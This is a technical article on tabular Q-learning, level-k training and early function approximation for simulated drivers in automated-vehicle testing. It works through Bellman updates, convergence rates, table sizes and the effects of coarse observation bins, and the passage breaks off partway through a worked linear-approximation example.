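# Tabular reinforcement learning and deep Q-networks in simulated multi-move traffic

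## Simulated drivers and the problem of choosing many moves in a row

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to make artificial drivers for traffic simulators. These drivers must handle multi-move scenarios, in which each driver makes a series of decisions and each decision affects the later ones. Pulling out to pass a lorry, for example, changes which cars are nearby when it is time to pull back in. Early versions learned a table with one value for every combination of observation and action. Later versions replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that computes the values instead of storing them. The network can process a much more detailed view of the road, but it also introduces errors that are absent or milder with a table.

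Simulated drivers matter because an automated vehicle under test needs other traffic to react to. Testing on public roads provides that traffic, but it is slow and puts people at some risk. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that automated vehicles would need 275 million fatality-free miles to match the reliability of human-driven cars. Much of the testing is therefore done in simulation, and regulators have started to ask how far they can trust it. UN rules for automated driving adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). In November, the International Organization for Standardization published a common method for judging virtual test environments, according to Highways News'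 *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*.

The behaviour of the surrounding cars is a weak point in simulation. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators typically move these cars by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the tested vehicle does, so if the tested vehicle brakes early, the car behind may drive straight through it. Rule-based cars do respond, but Rahmani and colleagues find that the traditional rules capture aggregate traffic much better than the variety among individual drivers. A safe merge in front of rule-based cars is therefore little evidence that the vehicle can merge safely in front of a driver who might speed up to close the gap.

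### A highway with seven actions

*Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2020) simulates a five-lane highway that forms a loop 600 metres long. The driver being trained or tested, usually called the ego driver, shares the road with up to 125 other cars. It perceives at most nine of them: the car ahead in its own lane, plus the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind in each of the two lanes to the left and the two to the right. The ego driver perceives the distance and relative speed of each of these cars, and also knows which lane it is in.

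At every step the driver picks one of seven actions: maintain speed, accelerate, accelerate hard, brake, brake hard, move one lane left or move one lane right. Ordinary acceleration and braking range from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second squared, and the hard versions are around 3.5. After each step the driver receives a reward, a single number that adds up four concerns:

$$R = w_1 c + w_2 s + w_3 d + w_4 e$$

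- $c$ (crashes) is −1 if the driver crashes or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise.
- $s$ (speed) is the driver's speed minus the midpoint of the allowed range, divided by the maximum speed. It turns positive above about 12.3 metres per second; the maximum is about 24.6.
- $d$ (headway) is −1 if the car in front is closer than 11 metres, 1 if it is farther than 27 metres, and 0 in between.
- $e$ (effort) is 0 for maintaining speed, −0.25 for ordinary acceleration or braking, −0.5 for the hard versions and −1 for a lane change.

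The designer chooses the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$, which determine how the simulated driver behaves, including how aggressive it is. In an earlier three-lane model with the same four concerns, Li and colleagues put a weight of 10,000 on violations of the safe zone around the car, 5 on speed, and 1 each on headway and effort. With these weights, a driver would need a very long stretch of fast driving to make up for a single violation.

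### Action values and the Bellman equation

The state is the full situation on the road, including the position and speed of every car. The observation is the part of the state that the driver perceives, which can be much less than the whole. In the model of Li and colleagues, the driver cannot see cars that are more than 63 metres away or hidden behind another car. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Training searches for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

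Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward at each step does not always earn the most reward over time. For example, a driver might be travelling at the midpoint speed, 20 metres behind another car, with an empty lane to the left. In this example, the weights on headway and effort are both 1, speed stays constant, and the driver can only maintain or change lane. Maintaining earns 0. Changing lane earns −1 for the effort and then 1 per step for the open road, but a driver who looks only one step ahead will stay behind the other car forever.

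To compare such options, a learning method needs a number for the long run. The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step it lies in the future. Albaba and Yildiz set it to 0.975, so that a reward forty steps away still counts for a little over a third of its face value. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

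$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at step $t$, and $E$ is the average over all random outcomes, including what the other drivers do.

Every term after the first contains at least one factor of $\gamma$. Taking it out leaves $r_{t+1} + \gamma\,(r_{t+2} + \gamma r_{t+3} + \dots)$, and the part in brackets is just the discounted sum of rewards counted from the next step. If the driver acts as well as possible from there on, the expected size of that sum is the highest action value available in the next state. Writing $Q^*$ for the action values of the best possible policy gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

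$$Q^*(s,a) = E\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(s', b)\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward that follows the action, $s'$ is the state the action leads to, and $b$ is any of the seven actions available in $s'$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it.

For the driver stuck behind another car, the open lane is worth 1 per step forever, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40 with a discount factor of 0.975. Changing lane now is therefore worth −1 + 0.975 × 40 = 38, while maintaining now and changing lane next is worth 0 + 0.975 × 38 = 37.05. The driver should change lane now, but the margin is under 3 percent, so a fairly small error in either value would reverse the decision.

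The equation strictly holds only for states, but drivers have only observations. Two situations that look identical from the driver's seat can call for different actions if one of them has a fast car just out of view. Li and colleagues therefore chose a learning algorithm designed for partial views, which guarantees only a local maximum of average reward. Albaba and Yildiz follow the common practice of applying the equation to observations as though they were states. Even perfectly learned values would then be averages over whatever the driver cannot see.

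### Sequences of actions

The obvious way to plan several moves is to list every sequence and score each one. Li and colleagues tested a vehicle controller that does this for two moves. It scores all 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of actions, assuming that every other car maintains its speed, then carries out the first action of the best pair and starts again. Three moves would give 343 sequences, and ten would give $7^{10}$ = 282,475,249.

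The Bellman equation makes the list unnecessary. A driver with correct action values compares seven numbers and takes the action with the highest, because each number already includes the results of acting well later. The comparison takes the same amount of computation whether the consequences last two steps or two hundred, but the driver needs a value for every situation it might meet.

### Joint choices and level-k training

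Those values depend on what the other drivers do. If they are choosing too, each added driver multiplies the number of joint choices by seven, giving 49 combinations for two drivers and 343 for three. With 125 cars and the ego driver on the road, a single step allows $7^{126}$ combinations, a number with 107 digits. A planner cannot work out each driver's best action separately, because it depends on what the others do. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists this growth, which is exponential in both the number of agents and the planning horizon, among the typical problems of game-theoretic driving models.

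Level-k reasoning gets around it with an idea from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play strategic games. People seem to reason to different depths, and each assumes that the others reason one step less deeply. Albaba and Yildiz turn this into a training procedure:

1. Level-0 drivers follow fixed rules. They brake hard if the car in front is close and getting closer. They brake normally if it is close and keeping its distance, or at a medium distance and getting closer. They accelerate if it is far away, or at a medium distance and moving off, and otherwise they maintain speed. They never change lane.
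2. To produce a level-1 driver, the researchers fill the road with level-0 drivers and add one ego driver, whose policy at first gives all seven actions equal probability. The ego driver learns by reinforcement learning to respond as well as it can to level-0 traffic. Its finished policy is the level-1 policy.
3. For level-2, they give every surrounding car a copy of the level-1 policy and train a new ego driver among them. The traffic now changes lanes and reacts to the ego driver.
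4. For level-3, they repeat the procedure in level-2 traffic.

Only one driver learns at any stage. The others follow finished policies, so the learner can treat them as part of the environment, and only one policy has to be computed. Albaba and Yildiz (2019) describe this as the method's main attraction in *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems*, a review of its use for road and air traffic. Simulating a step takes 126 separate decisions rather than a search through joint decisions. In the 2020 highway model, each level took about 20 hours to train on one consumer computer. After training, a simulator can mix levels on the same road, with all drivers reacting to one another simultaneously.

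Researchers choose how many levels to train based on how deeply they think people reason. Albaba and Yildiz stop at level-3 because some experiments have found no deeper reasoning than that. Li and colleagues stop at level-2, arguing that level-3 players are very rare. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) also stop at level-2 in *CHARMS*, a more recent level-k model of a three-lane highway, citing experiments in which people averaged about 1.5 steps of reasoning.

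The procedure has two obvious weaknesses. A level-2 driver responds well to level-1 traffic but may respond badly to anything else, and every level carries over the quirks of the level-0 rules. The choice of level-0 can also affect training itself. Wang and colleagues saw level-1 rewards oscillate for the first 400,000 training steps, which they attribute to level-0 cars that do not interact with anyone, while most of their level-2 drivers settled after 100,000. In their 2019 review, Albaba and Yildiz reply that mistaken beliefs are an advantage in a model of human beings, who misjudge each other all the time, especially when they have no history together. That seems right, but it shows only that real drivers make mistakes, and recorded traffic is needed to determine whether they make these particular ones.

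### Why not solve the game directly?

The main alternative in this literature is the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action first and the followers respond. It suits driving quite well, since a car that starts to change lanes forces the cars behind it to respond. Li and colleagues built a Stackelberg controller in which the controlled vehicle leads and the two cars immediately behind it follow. The leader picks the action whose worst outcome, across all the followers' possible responses, is least bad. With seven actions per car, the controller has to check 343 combinations for one move, and it would have to check 117,649 if all three cars planned two moves.

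Assuming the worst about the followers is simpler than computing a full Stackelberg solution, in which they pursue their own interests. For the full solution, the leader has to work out the first follower's best response to each of the leader's possible actions, and that response depends in turn on how the second follower will respond to it, so the optimisations are nested. This can still be manageable with three players. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) treats a three-car lane change as two successive two-player games. With more players, the computation required grows steeply. Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who Plays First?* that each additional round of decisions moves the problem up a class of computational difficulty. Even with two players whose problems are linear, it is NP-hard, so no known method solves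 every case in polynomial time.

The number of players at which the approach becomes impractical depends on the formulation. Li and colleagues put the limit at three players, and Albaba and Yildiz put it at two. Looser requirements can allow more players. Hu and colleagues coordinate eight simulated aircraft in real time, but they accept a solution that is only locally optimal, and their aircraft interact only by avoiding collisions. Level-k training handles more than a hundred drivers because it does not try to find an equilibrium.

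### What the driver has to observe

Suppose the driver sorts each distance into three categories and each relative speed into three. One observed car then gives nine possible observations, and each additional car multiplies the total by nine. With nine cars and five lanes, there are almost two billion possible observations. If the driver also noticed whether each of the nine cars was signalling, that would multiply the total by another $2^9$ = 512.

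Neither the Bellman equation nor level-k training reduces the number of observations. The Bellman equation requires a value for each observation, so it is practical only when there are few enough of them. Level-k training fixes how the other drivers behave, but they still appear in every possible arrangement around the ego driver, who has to tell those arrangements apart.

A table can still work when a driver makes many moves in a row. A driver who watched only the car ahead would need 9 × 7 = 63 values, whether the trip took ten moves or ten thousand. Li and colleagues used tables to train drivers who observed five cars, and ran them in simulations lasting 200 seconds. The difficulty is how much a driver must observe to make those moves well. The driver with 63 values cannot change lanes sensibly, because it cannot tell whether the neighbouring lane is empty. A driver who observes five cars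 can check the neighbouring lane, but not the lane beyond, where another car may be about to move into the same gap. Albaba and Yildiz attribute their drivers' more realistic crash rates to removing such blind spots. Covering the two outer lanes means observing four more cars, which multiplies the number of possible observations by $9^4$ = 6,561.

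## How a table of action values is learned and why it stops scaling

A table of action values has one row for every observation and one column for every action. Nobody knows the values in advance, so training usually starts with zeros everywhere and corrects them with experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects one entry at every step:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(o',b) - Q(o,a)\right]$$

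Here $o$ is the observation, $a$ is the action the driver took, $r$ is the reward that followed and $o'$ is the next observation. The target, $r + \gamma \max_b Q(o',b)$, has the same form as the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, but uses one actual outcome instead of an average, and the current table entries instead of the correct values. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the target.

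Suppose the driver is stuck behind another car beside an empty lane. Partway through training, the entry for changing lane is 20, the best entry for driving in the open lane is 30, and the step size is 0.1. The driver changes lane and receives −1 for the effort. The target is −1 + 0.975 × 30 = 28.25, which is 8.25 above the current entry, so the entry rises by a tenth of that difference, to 20.825. The target is below the correct value of 38 because the open-lane entry is still 30 instead of 40. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. With a table, the resulting error fades as the open-lane entry improves.

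The target uses the value of the best next action, even if the driver takes a different one. The driver can therefore experiment during training and still learn the values of the best policy. Learning the value of one policy from experience produced by another is called off-policy learning.

### When the values converge

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under three conditions:

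1. Rewards are bounded, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.
2. The driver keeps trying every action in every state, without end.
3. For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.

Training has to include some actions that don't have the highest entry in the table, because early entries can be misleading. If every entry starts at 0, the stuck driver's first lane change has a target of −1, so its entry falls to −0.1. The entry for maintaining speed is still 0, so a driver who always takes the action with the highest entry will stay behind the other car forever, and the lane-change entry will stay at −0.1 when it should rise to 38.

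The step sizes must sum to infinity so that an entry can reach the correct value from any starting value. The sum of their squares must be finite so that the steps shrink fast enough for random variation to average out. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit to an entry meets both requirements. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so in a random environment the entry will keep fluctuating around the correct value.

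The proof by Watkins and Dayan turns the training history into a card game. Each card lists the state, action, reward and next state from one training step. To play an action, the player searches the deck from the top for a card with the same state and action, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is the step size used at that point in training. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and continues with the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom of the deck gets the entry's starting value, and the game ends. The Q-learning entries equal the best expected scores in this game, and as the deck grows, the game gets closer to the real environment. But if the deck has no cards for some state and action, the entry for that pair keeps its starting value, however large the deck is.

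The theorem describes what happens in the limit and puts no bound on how long it takes. In the open lane, maintaining speed earns 1 per step and is worth 40. Each visit closes only a small part of the gap, because the target depends on the entry itself and is never far ahead of it. With a discount factor of 0.975, a visit closes a fraction $\alpha/40$ of the remaining gap. Starting from 0, with no randomness at all, the entry reaches 36 after the following number of visits:

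| Step size on the $n$th visit | Visits needed to reach 36 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 920 |
| $1/n^{0.8}$ | about 2.7 million |
| $1/n$ | more than $10^{39}$ |

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved the general pattern in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*. With a step size of $1/n$, the time needed can grow exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 40 here. With $1/n^{\omega}$, for $\omega$ between 1/2 and 1, it grows only polynomially. The constant step size does best in the table because the example has no random variation to average out. In general, constant step sizes leave a persistent bias, while polynomially shrinking ones can be prohibitively slow, a trade-off that *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* describes as well known.

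### An algorithm for drivers with a partial view

The convergence theorem applies to states, but drivers have only observations, so the first condition fails. Li and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan designed for this case in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, as did Albaba and Yildiz in the highway model of their 2019 review.

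The algorithm maximises the average reward per step over a long run. It needs a single overall score because, when one observation can stand for several different situations, generally no policy is best for every observation at once. It also allows the policy to be random, which can be an advantage with a partial view. Suppose a driver can get stuck in two places that look identical, and the way out is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A driver who always tries the left will sooner or later be stuck for good, while one who chooses at random each time will get out of both.

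In this algorithm, $Q(o,a)$ measures how much more than the average reward the driver collects after taking action $a$ on observing $o$. The algorithm estimates it with two updates per step:

$$\beta_t(o,a) = \left(1 - \frac{\chi_t}{K_t}\right)\gamma_t\,\beta_{t-1}(o,a) + \frac{\chi_t}{K_t}$$

$$Q_t(o,a) = \left(1 - \frac{\chi_t}{K_t}\right)Q_{t-1}(o,a) + \beta_t(o,a)\,(R_t - \bar{R})$$

Here $R_t$ is the current reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. $K_t$ counts how often the driver has taken this action on this observation, and $\chi_t$ is 1 if the driver is doing so now and 0 otherwise. $\beta_t$ is the weight of the current reward in the entry. It is 1 on the first visit and is multiplied by $\gamma_t$ at every later step, so rewards soon after the visit count more than distant ones. On the second visit $K_t$ is 2, so the algorithm halves the old total and gives the new run of rewards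 a weight of one half, which makes the entry the average of the two runs. The discount factor $\gamma_t$ rises towards 1 during training because a long-run average should not favour early rewards.

The entry is an average of the observed rewards that followed the action, and these formulas use neither a maximum nor bootstrapping. A matching pair of updates gives $V(o)$, the value of the observation before the driver chooses an action.

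The policy then shifts slightly towards the best-looking action:

$$\pi(a \mid o) \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid o) + \varepsilon\,\pi^1(a \mid o)$$

The policy $\pi^1$ always takes the action with the highest $Q(o,a)$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Jaakkola and colleagues proved that a small enough shift toward $\pi^1$ raises the average reward as long as, for some observation, the best action has a value above $V(o)$. The shift has to be small because the policy affects which situations produce each observation. A driver that starts to overtake more often will end up among faster cars, so the values it measured under the old policy will no longer be right.

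Li and colleagues start with equal probabilities for all seven actions. At each improvement, they add 0.01 to the probability of the best action, then rescale all seven to add up to 1. Raising an action's probability from one in seven to 90 percent takes 216 improvements in its favour.

Once no observation has an action better than its current average, the policy has reached a local maximum. No small change will improve it, though a very different policy might be better. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports Littman's proof that finding the best policy based only on the current observation is NP-hard, so it is reasonable to settle for a local maximum. However, the proof that the method reaches one covers only a version that finishes estimating the values before each change of policy. Li and colleagues update the values and the policy together at every step, and estimate the average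 from recent rewards. This is faster, but it is guaranteed to reach a local maximum only if the values are already accurate.

### Counting observations and memory

Q-learning and the Jaakkola algorithm both need a table row for every possible observation. Li and colleagues' simulated driver watches five cars on a three-lane highway. It sorts each car's distance and relative speed into three categories each, so with three lanes there are $9^5 \times 3 = 3^{11}$ = 177,147 possible observations. With five lanes, there would be 295,245. The nine-car driver that Albaba and Yildiz introduced in 2020 has $3^{18} \times 5$ = 1,937,102,445 possible observations.

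Albaba and Yildiz describe the table's layout in their 2019 review. Each row holds one observation, with four columns for its identifier, value, visit count and weight $\beta$, and four more per action for the action's probability, value, visit count and weight. With seven actions, a row has 32 columns and takes up 256 bytes at 8 bytes per number.

| What the driver observes | Observations | Action values | Memory |
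|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cars, 3 lanes | 177,147 | 1,240,029 | 45 MB |
| 5 cars, 5 lanes | 295,245 | 2,066,715 | 76 MB |
| 9 cars, 5 lanes | 1,937,102,445 | 13,559,717,115 | 496 GB |

Their model of air traffic grew in a similar way. In a two-dimensional airspace, a simulated pilot has 421,875 possible observations and chooses among three actions (turn left, go straight or turn right). The table of action values takes 54 MB. Allowing aircraft to climb and descend adds six more variables with five possible values each, which multiplies the number of observations by $5^6$ = 15,625. Albaba and Yildiz estimated that the new table would take about 800 GB and concluded that they needed an approximate method.

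Memory on this scale is expensive but available. Albaba and Yildiz trained their drivers in 2020 on a computer with 32 GB, while some servers have more than a terabyte. Plain Q-learning also needs much less memory than the Jaakkola algorithm because it doesn't have to store the probabilities, counts and weights. At 8 bytes each, its 13.6 billion action values take up 108 GB.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle, at least for the Jaakkola algorithm. At every step, the algorithm reduces the weight and updates the accumulated reward of every entry, so the time per step is proportional to the size of the table. Visiting every observation once takes at least as many steps as there are observations, so the total time grows with the square of the number of observations, as Albaba and Yildiz show. They count about 84 operations per observation at each step when there are seven actions. On a machine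 that performs a trillion operations per second, visiting every observation once on a five-lane road would take about 7 seconds with five cars and ten years with nine cars.

Plain Q-learning avoids this quadratic growth in computation because each step looks up seven values and changes one entry, whatever the size of the table. Skipping entries that the driver has never visited could also save a lot of computation in the Jaakkola algorithm, since their weights are still zero.

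### Experience runs out first

A bigger or faster computer can store and update the table, but the driver still has to visit the entries. In the 2020 highway model, Albaba and Yildiz trained each driver for 5,000 episodes of 100 steps, or 500,000 steps at most. If every step landed on a different entry, the driver would visit 0.004 percent of the 13.6 billion entries in the nine-car table, or up to 24 percent of the table for five cars on five lanes. Visiting every entry of the nine-car table once would take more than 27,000 such training runs.

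The table also makes poor use of each visit, because a visit updates only one entry. Suppose a driver in the middle lane moves left in front of a car that is close behind and approaching, and crashes. The value of moving left falls only for that observation. There are $9^8$ = 43,046,721 observations in which that car is in the same position and only the other eight cars differ, and the driver must learn not to move left in each of them separately. Li and colleagues avoided this particular problem by forbidding lane changes towards a car that is close and approaching. This sped up training, but such rules can only prevent mistakes that the designer already knows about.

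A single visit is also far from enough for an accurate value. The sample complexity of a learning method is the number of samples it needs to bring every entry within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the correct value. For Q-learning with at least two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, found that this number is on the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

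where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier results had a fifth power in place of the fourth, including the best bound that follows from the work of Even-Dar and Mansour. With a discount factor of 0.975, the fourth power contributes $40^4$ = 2.56 million. For an error of 1, on values that can reach 40, the formula therefore gives about 2.56 million samples per entry, or $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ for the nine-car table. Even an error of 1 could reverse the stuck driver's choice between 38 and 37.05.

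Methods that first build a model of the environment can need fewer samples. They can reach the theoretical minimum, which has a third power and comes to 64,000 samples per entry. Li, Cai and colleagues trace the extra factor in Q-learning to overestimation, the upward error from taking the maximum of noisy values.

These figures are for the hardest problems of a given size, and traffic could be much easier. But they also assume a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every entry in each round, which covers the table far more evenly than a driver following one route through traffic would. The totals for driving could therefore be off by a large factor in either direction. Both the Q-learning bound and the theoretical minimum are still proportional to the number of entries, so a table with 6,561 times as many entries needs 6,561 times as many samples.

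Li and colleagues had only 177,147 possible observations to cover, and they varied the traffic during training from an empty road to one near full capacity so that the driver would meet a large share of them. Some still came up too rarely. After training, they gave these observations the level-0 rule, which in their model only brakes or maintains speed. This is a cautious choice and probably better than leaving the actions close to random. However, a level-2 driver in an unusual situation then behaves like a driver with no strategy, and will not change lane even if that is the only way to avoid a collision.

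### Storing only what occurs

The figure of 1.9 billion includes many observations that no driver could have. Only a driver in the middle lane has two lanes on each side and can observe all nine cars. A driver in a lane next to the middle can observe at most seven, and a driver in an outermost lane at most five. Leaving out the cars that would be off the road gives $9^9 + 2 \times 9^7 + 2 \times 9^5$ = 397,104,525 observations, about a fifth of the full count. Many of the remaining observations will hardly ever occur. For example, a driver is very unlikely to see nine stable cars at once, because a relative speed counts as stable only if it is within 0.1 metres per second of zero.

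A program could therefore use a sparse table, which adds a row only when the driver meets a new observation. After 500,000 steps the table would have at most 500,000 rows and take up 128 MB, even with the bookkeeping of the Jaakkola algorithm. The memory figure of 496 GB is therefore not by itself a reason to give up on tables.

It helps much less with the shortage of experience. Even if only one in a thousand of the 397 million possible observations ever occurs, about 2.8 million entries remain, and 500,000 steps would give each an average of 0.18 visits. If an entry needs 920 visits, as in the example without randomness, 500,000 steps are enough to train 543 entries.

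Visits are not spread evenly across situations. If the common situations get most of them and the rare ones hardly matter, a sparse table might well produce traffic that looks right on average. The 2019 results of Albaba and Yildiz give this some support. During training, their five-car drivers' average reward levelled off fairly quickly, but the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all seven actions are equally likely, kept falling very slowly. Albaba and Yildiz attribute this to observations that the driver seldom meets, which have very little effect once a driving pattern has emerged. In two frequently visited observations, the entropy fell to very small values.

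But the same result means that the average reward can settle while the driver's choices in rare situations are still close to random. Li and colleagues stop training when the average reward settles, so their stopping rule would not detect this. This is a serious gap in a simulator used for safety testing, because once a driver has learned to avoid the common crashes, the crashes it still has are most likely to be uncommon ones.

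Level-k training also changes which situations are rare. A level-1 driver learns among cars that never change lane, but in level-2 training its copies drive among cars that do. Situations it seldom met while learning can become common, and the sparse table has either a poorly trained row for them or no row. The program then has to fall back on something like the level-0 rule, even if the table has well-trained rows for almost identical situations.

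## Shrinking the problem: coarser observations and early approximation

Before deep Q-networks, researchers had two main ways to simplify the driving problem. They could give the driver a coarser view of the road, so that the table was small enough to train. They could also compute values from a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers than a table has entries. Either way, the driver applies what it learns in one situation to others. It therefore needs less experience to learn when those situations require the same action, but it makes mistakes when they require different ones.

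### What wide bins hide

Binning replaces a measured quantity, such as distance, with a few categories. Albaba and Yildiz based their distance limits on recorded traffic on the US-101 highway. About half the time, the distance between successive cars was between 11 and 27 metres, so they labelled that range "nominal", anything shorter "close" and anything longer "far". These limits divide typical traffic fairly evenly, but they do not always separate situations that call for different actions.

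An ego driver closing on the car ahead at speed $v$ and braking at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to lose that closing speed. The table gives this distance for the model's braking actions at a closing speed of 8 metres per second, with braking rates in metres per second squared.

| Braking | Distance needed | With a 12 m gap | With a 26 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average (1.5) | 21.3 m | crash | no crash |
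| Ordinary, strongest (2.5) | 12.8 m | crash | no crash |
| Hard (3.5) | 9.1 m | no crash | no crash |

The driver has to brake hard at 12 metres but can brake normally at 26 metres. Both gaps are "nominal", so the table has only one row for both. The driver could brake normally at first and switch to hard braking once the gap falls below 11 metres and the observation changes to "close", but this is usually too late if it makes one decision per second. Starting from 12 metres, a second of normal braking at average strength leaves a gap of 4.75 metres and a closing speed of 6.5 metres per second. Hard braking then needs 6 metres to bring the closing speed to zero.

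More training does not help, because each value in the shared row is an average over every situation the row covers. If most of those situations are harmless, ordinary braking will look like the best choice and the driver will sometimes crash. If the crashes dominate the average, the driver will brake hard even with 26 metres to spare. The speed categories have the same problem, because "approaching" covers any closing speed above 0.1 metres per second. A 12-metre gap closes in a minute at 0.2 metres per second and in a second and a half at 8 metres per second.

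Better limits can reduce the harm from coarse observations without more categories. Li and colleagues set the upper limit of "close" at 21 metres, based on the distance a driver needs to avoid a violation by braking as hard as possible at the maximum closing speed. A driver in their model can therefore wait for "close" before braking hard. With a limit of 11 metres and hard braking of 3.5 metres per second squared, a driver who waits can lose only about 8.8 metres per second. But the 21-metre limit puts gaps of 5 and 20 metres in the same category.

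Li and colleagues justify coarse categories by arguing that people can hardly measure exact distances and only judge them as "close" or "far". In their 2019 review, Albaba and Yildiz likewise treat the noise from binning as part of modelling human perception. This is a reasonable argument for putting 12 and 13 metres in the same category, but most drivers can tell 12 metres from 26. By 2020, Albaba and Yildiz warned that coarse observations can lead to inaccurate decisions in critical conditions, and they tested a second version of their driver that used the measured distances and speeds.

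### Cars that drop out of view

In Li and colleagues' simulation, when the ego driver sees no car in a given position within its 63-metre range, it records one that is "far" and "moving away". In one of their example scenes, the car directly ahead is just out of range and travelling at the ego driver's speed, but the ego driver still records it as moving away. In the right-hand lane, a car behind the ego driver hides another one farther back.

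The car that is out of range poses little danger. Speeds in this model run from 62 to 98 kilometres per hour, so one car can gain on another by at most 10 metres per second. A lane change takes two seconds, so a car that starts 64 metres behind will still be at least 44 metres away afterwards. The hidden car is more dangerous because it might be catching up quickly with the car in front of it and swerve into the ego driver's lane to avoid a collision, with no warning in the ego driver's observation.

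The driver also cannot respond to cars it does not observe. Even the nine-car driver, which covers the outer lanes, does not observe the car directly behind it in its own lane, so it brakes just as hard with a lorry five metres behind as with nobody there. In a simulator, such a driver would brake without regard to an automated vehicle following it.

### Which gaps a finer view can fill

A problem is partially observable if different states can produce the same observation but differ in what is likely to happen next. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a policy based only on the current observation is suboptimal in such problems, and that an optimal policy may need the entire history of observations and actions.

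Finer observations solve only part of this problem:

| What the driver is missing | Would a finer observation provide it? |
|---|---|
| Exact distances and speeds within a bin | Yes, with narrower bins or measured values |
| Cars two lanes away or directly behind | Yes, by adding them to the observation |
| A car hidden behind another | No, but the driver might remember seeing it earlier |
| Whether another driver intends to change lane | No, though past behaviour gives clues |
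| Whether the car ahead has been braking repeatedly | No, this takes a record of earlier observations |

An experiment with simulated aircraft gives some idea of how much each part matters. In *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Musavi, Manzoor and Yildiz (2018) ran 5,000 random encounters between two aircraft with level-k pilots. They counted a violation when the aircraft came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. When a pilot met the kind of opponent it had trained against, extending its view from 5 to 10 nautical miles cut the violation rate from 96.6 to 11.9 percent. The first figure is high because a pilot with a 5-nautical-mile view notices the other aircraft only when it is already too close.

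When both pilots reasoned at the same level, the rate was still 41.2 percent with the longer view, because each was wrong about how the other would react. Musavi and colleagues then let pilots learn a little during the encounter. If a conflict persisted after a pilot had acted, the pilot switched to a different level with 50 percent probability. With the 10-mile view, this reduced violations from 11.1 to 2.6 percent, excluding encounters that no manoeuvre could have resolved. The switching rule is crude, so the size of the improvement suggests that even a short history is valuable.

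Murphy describes two common ways to add history. The driver can treat its last few observations as a single one, or use a recurrent neural network, which maintains an internal summary of the past. The first option makes a table much larger. For the three-lane driver that watches five cars, combining just two successive observations would raise the number of rows from 177,147 to about 31 billion. Musavi and colleagues compromised by adding only the pilot's own previous action, which multiplies the number of observations by five.

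### Linear function approximation

A table with these bins treats gaps of 12 and 26 metres as identical, yet it learns separately about gaps of 10.9 and 11.1 metres. Function approximation can avoid both problems by computing values from a formula with adjustable parameters. In the linear version, the designer describes each observation $o$ with a list of numbers $x_1(o), \dots, x_n(o)$, known as features. Each action has one weight per feature:

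$$Q(o,a) = w_{a,1}\,x_1(o) + w_{a,2}\,x_2(o) + \dots + w_{a,n}\,x_n(o)$$

Q-learning then adjusts the weights instead of a single entry:

$$w_{a,i} \leftarrow w_{a,i} + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(o',b) - Q(o,a)\right]x_i(o)$$

A table is the special case with one feature for each possible observation, where the current observation's feature is 1 and all the others are 0.

Suppose the action is to maintain speed and the two features are the constant 1 and the braking rate needed to avoid a collision, $v^2/2g$ for a closing speed $v$ and a gap $g$. The weights are 10 and −2. The driver is closing at 8 metres per second with a gap of 16 metres, so the braking rate needed is 2 and the value is 10 − 2 × 2 = 6. If the target is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the weights become 9.5 and −3.

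| Situation | Braking needed | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m gap, closing at 8 m/s | 2 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 32 m gap, closing at 8 m/s | 1 | 8 | 6.5 |
| No car ahead | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

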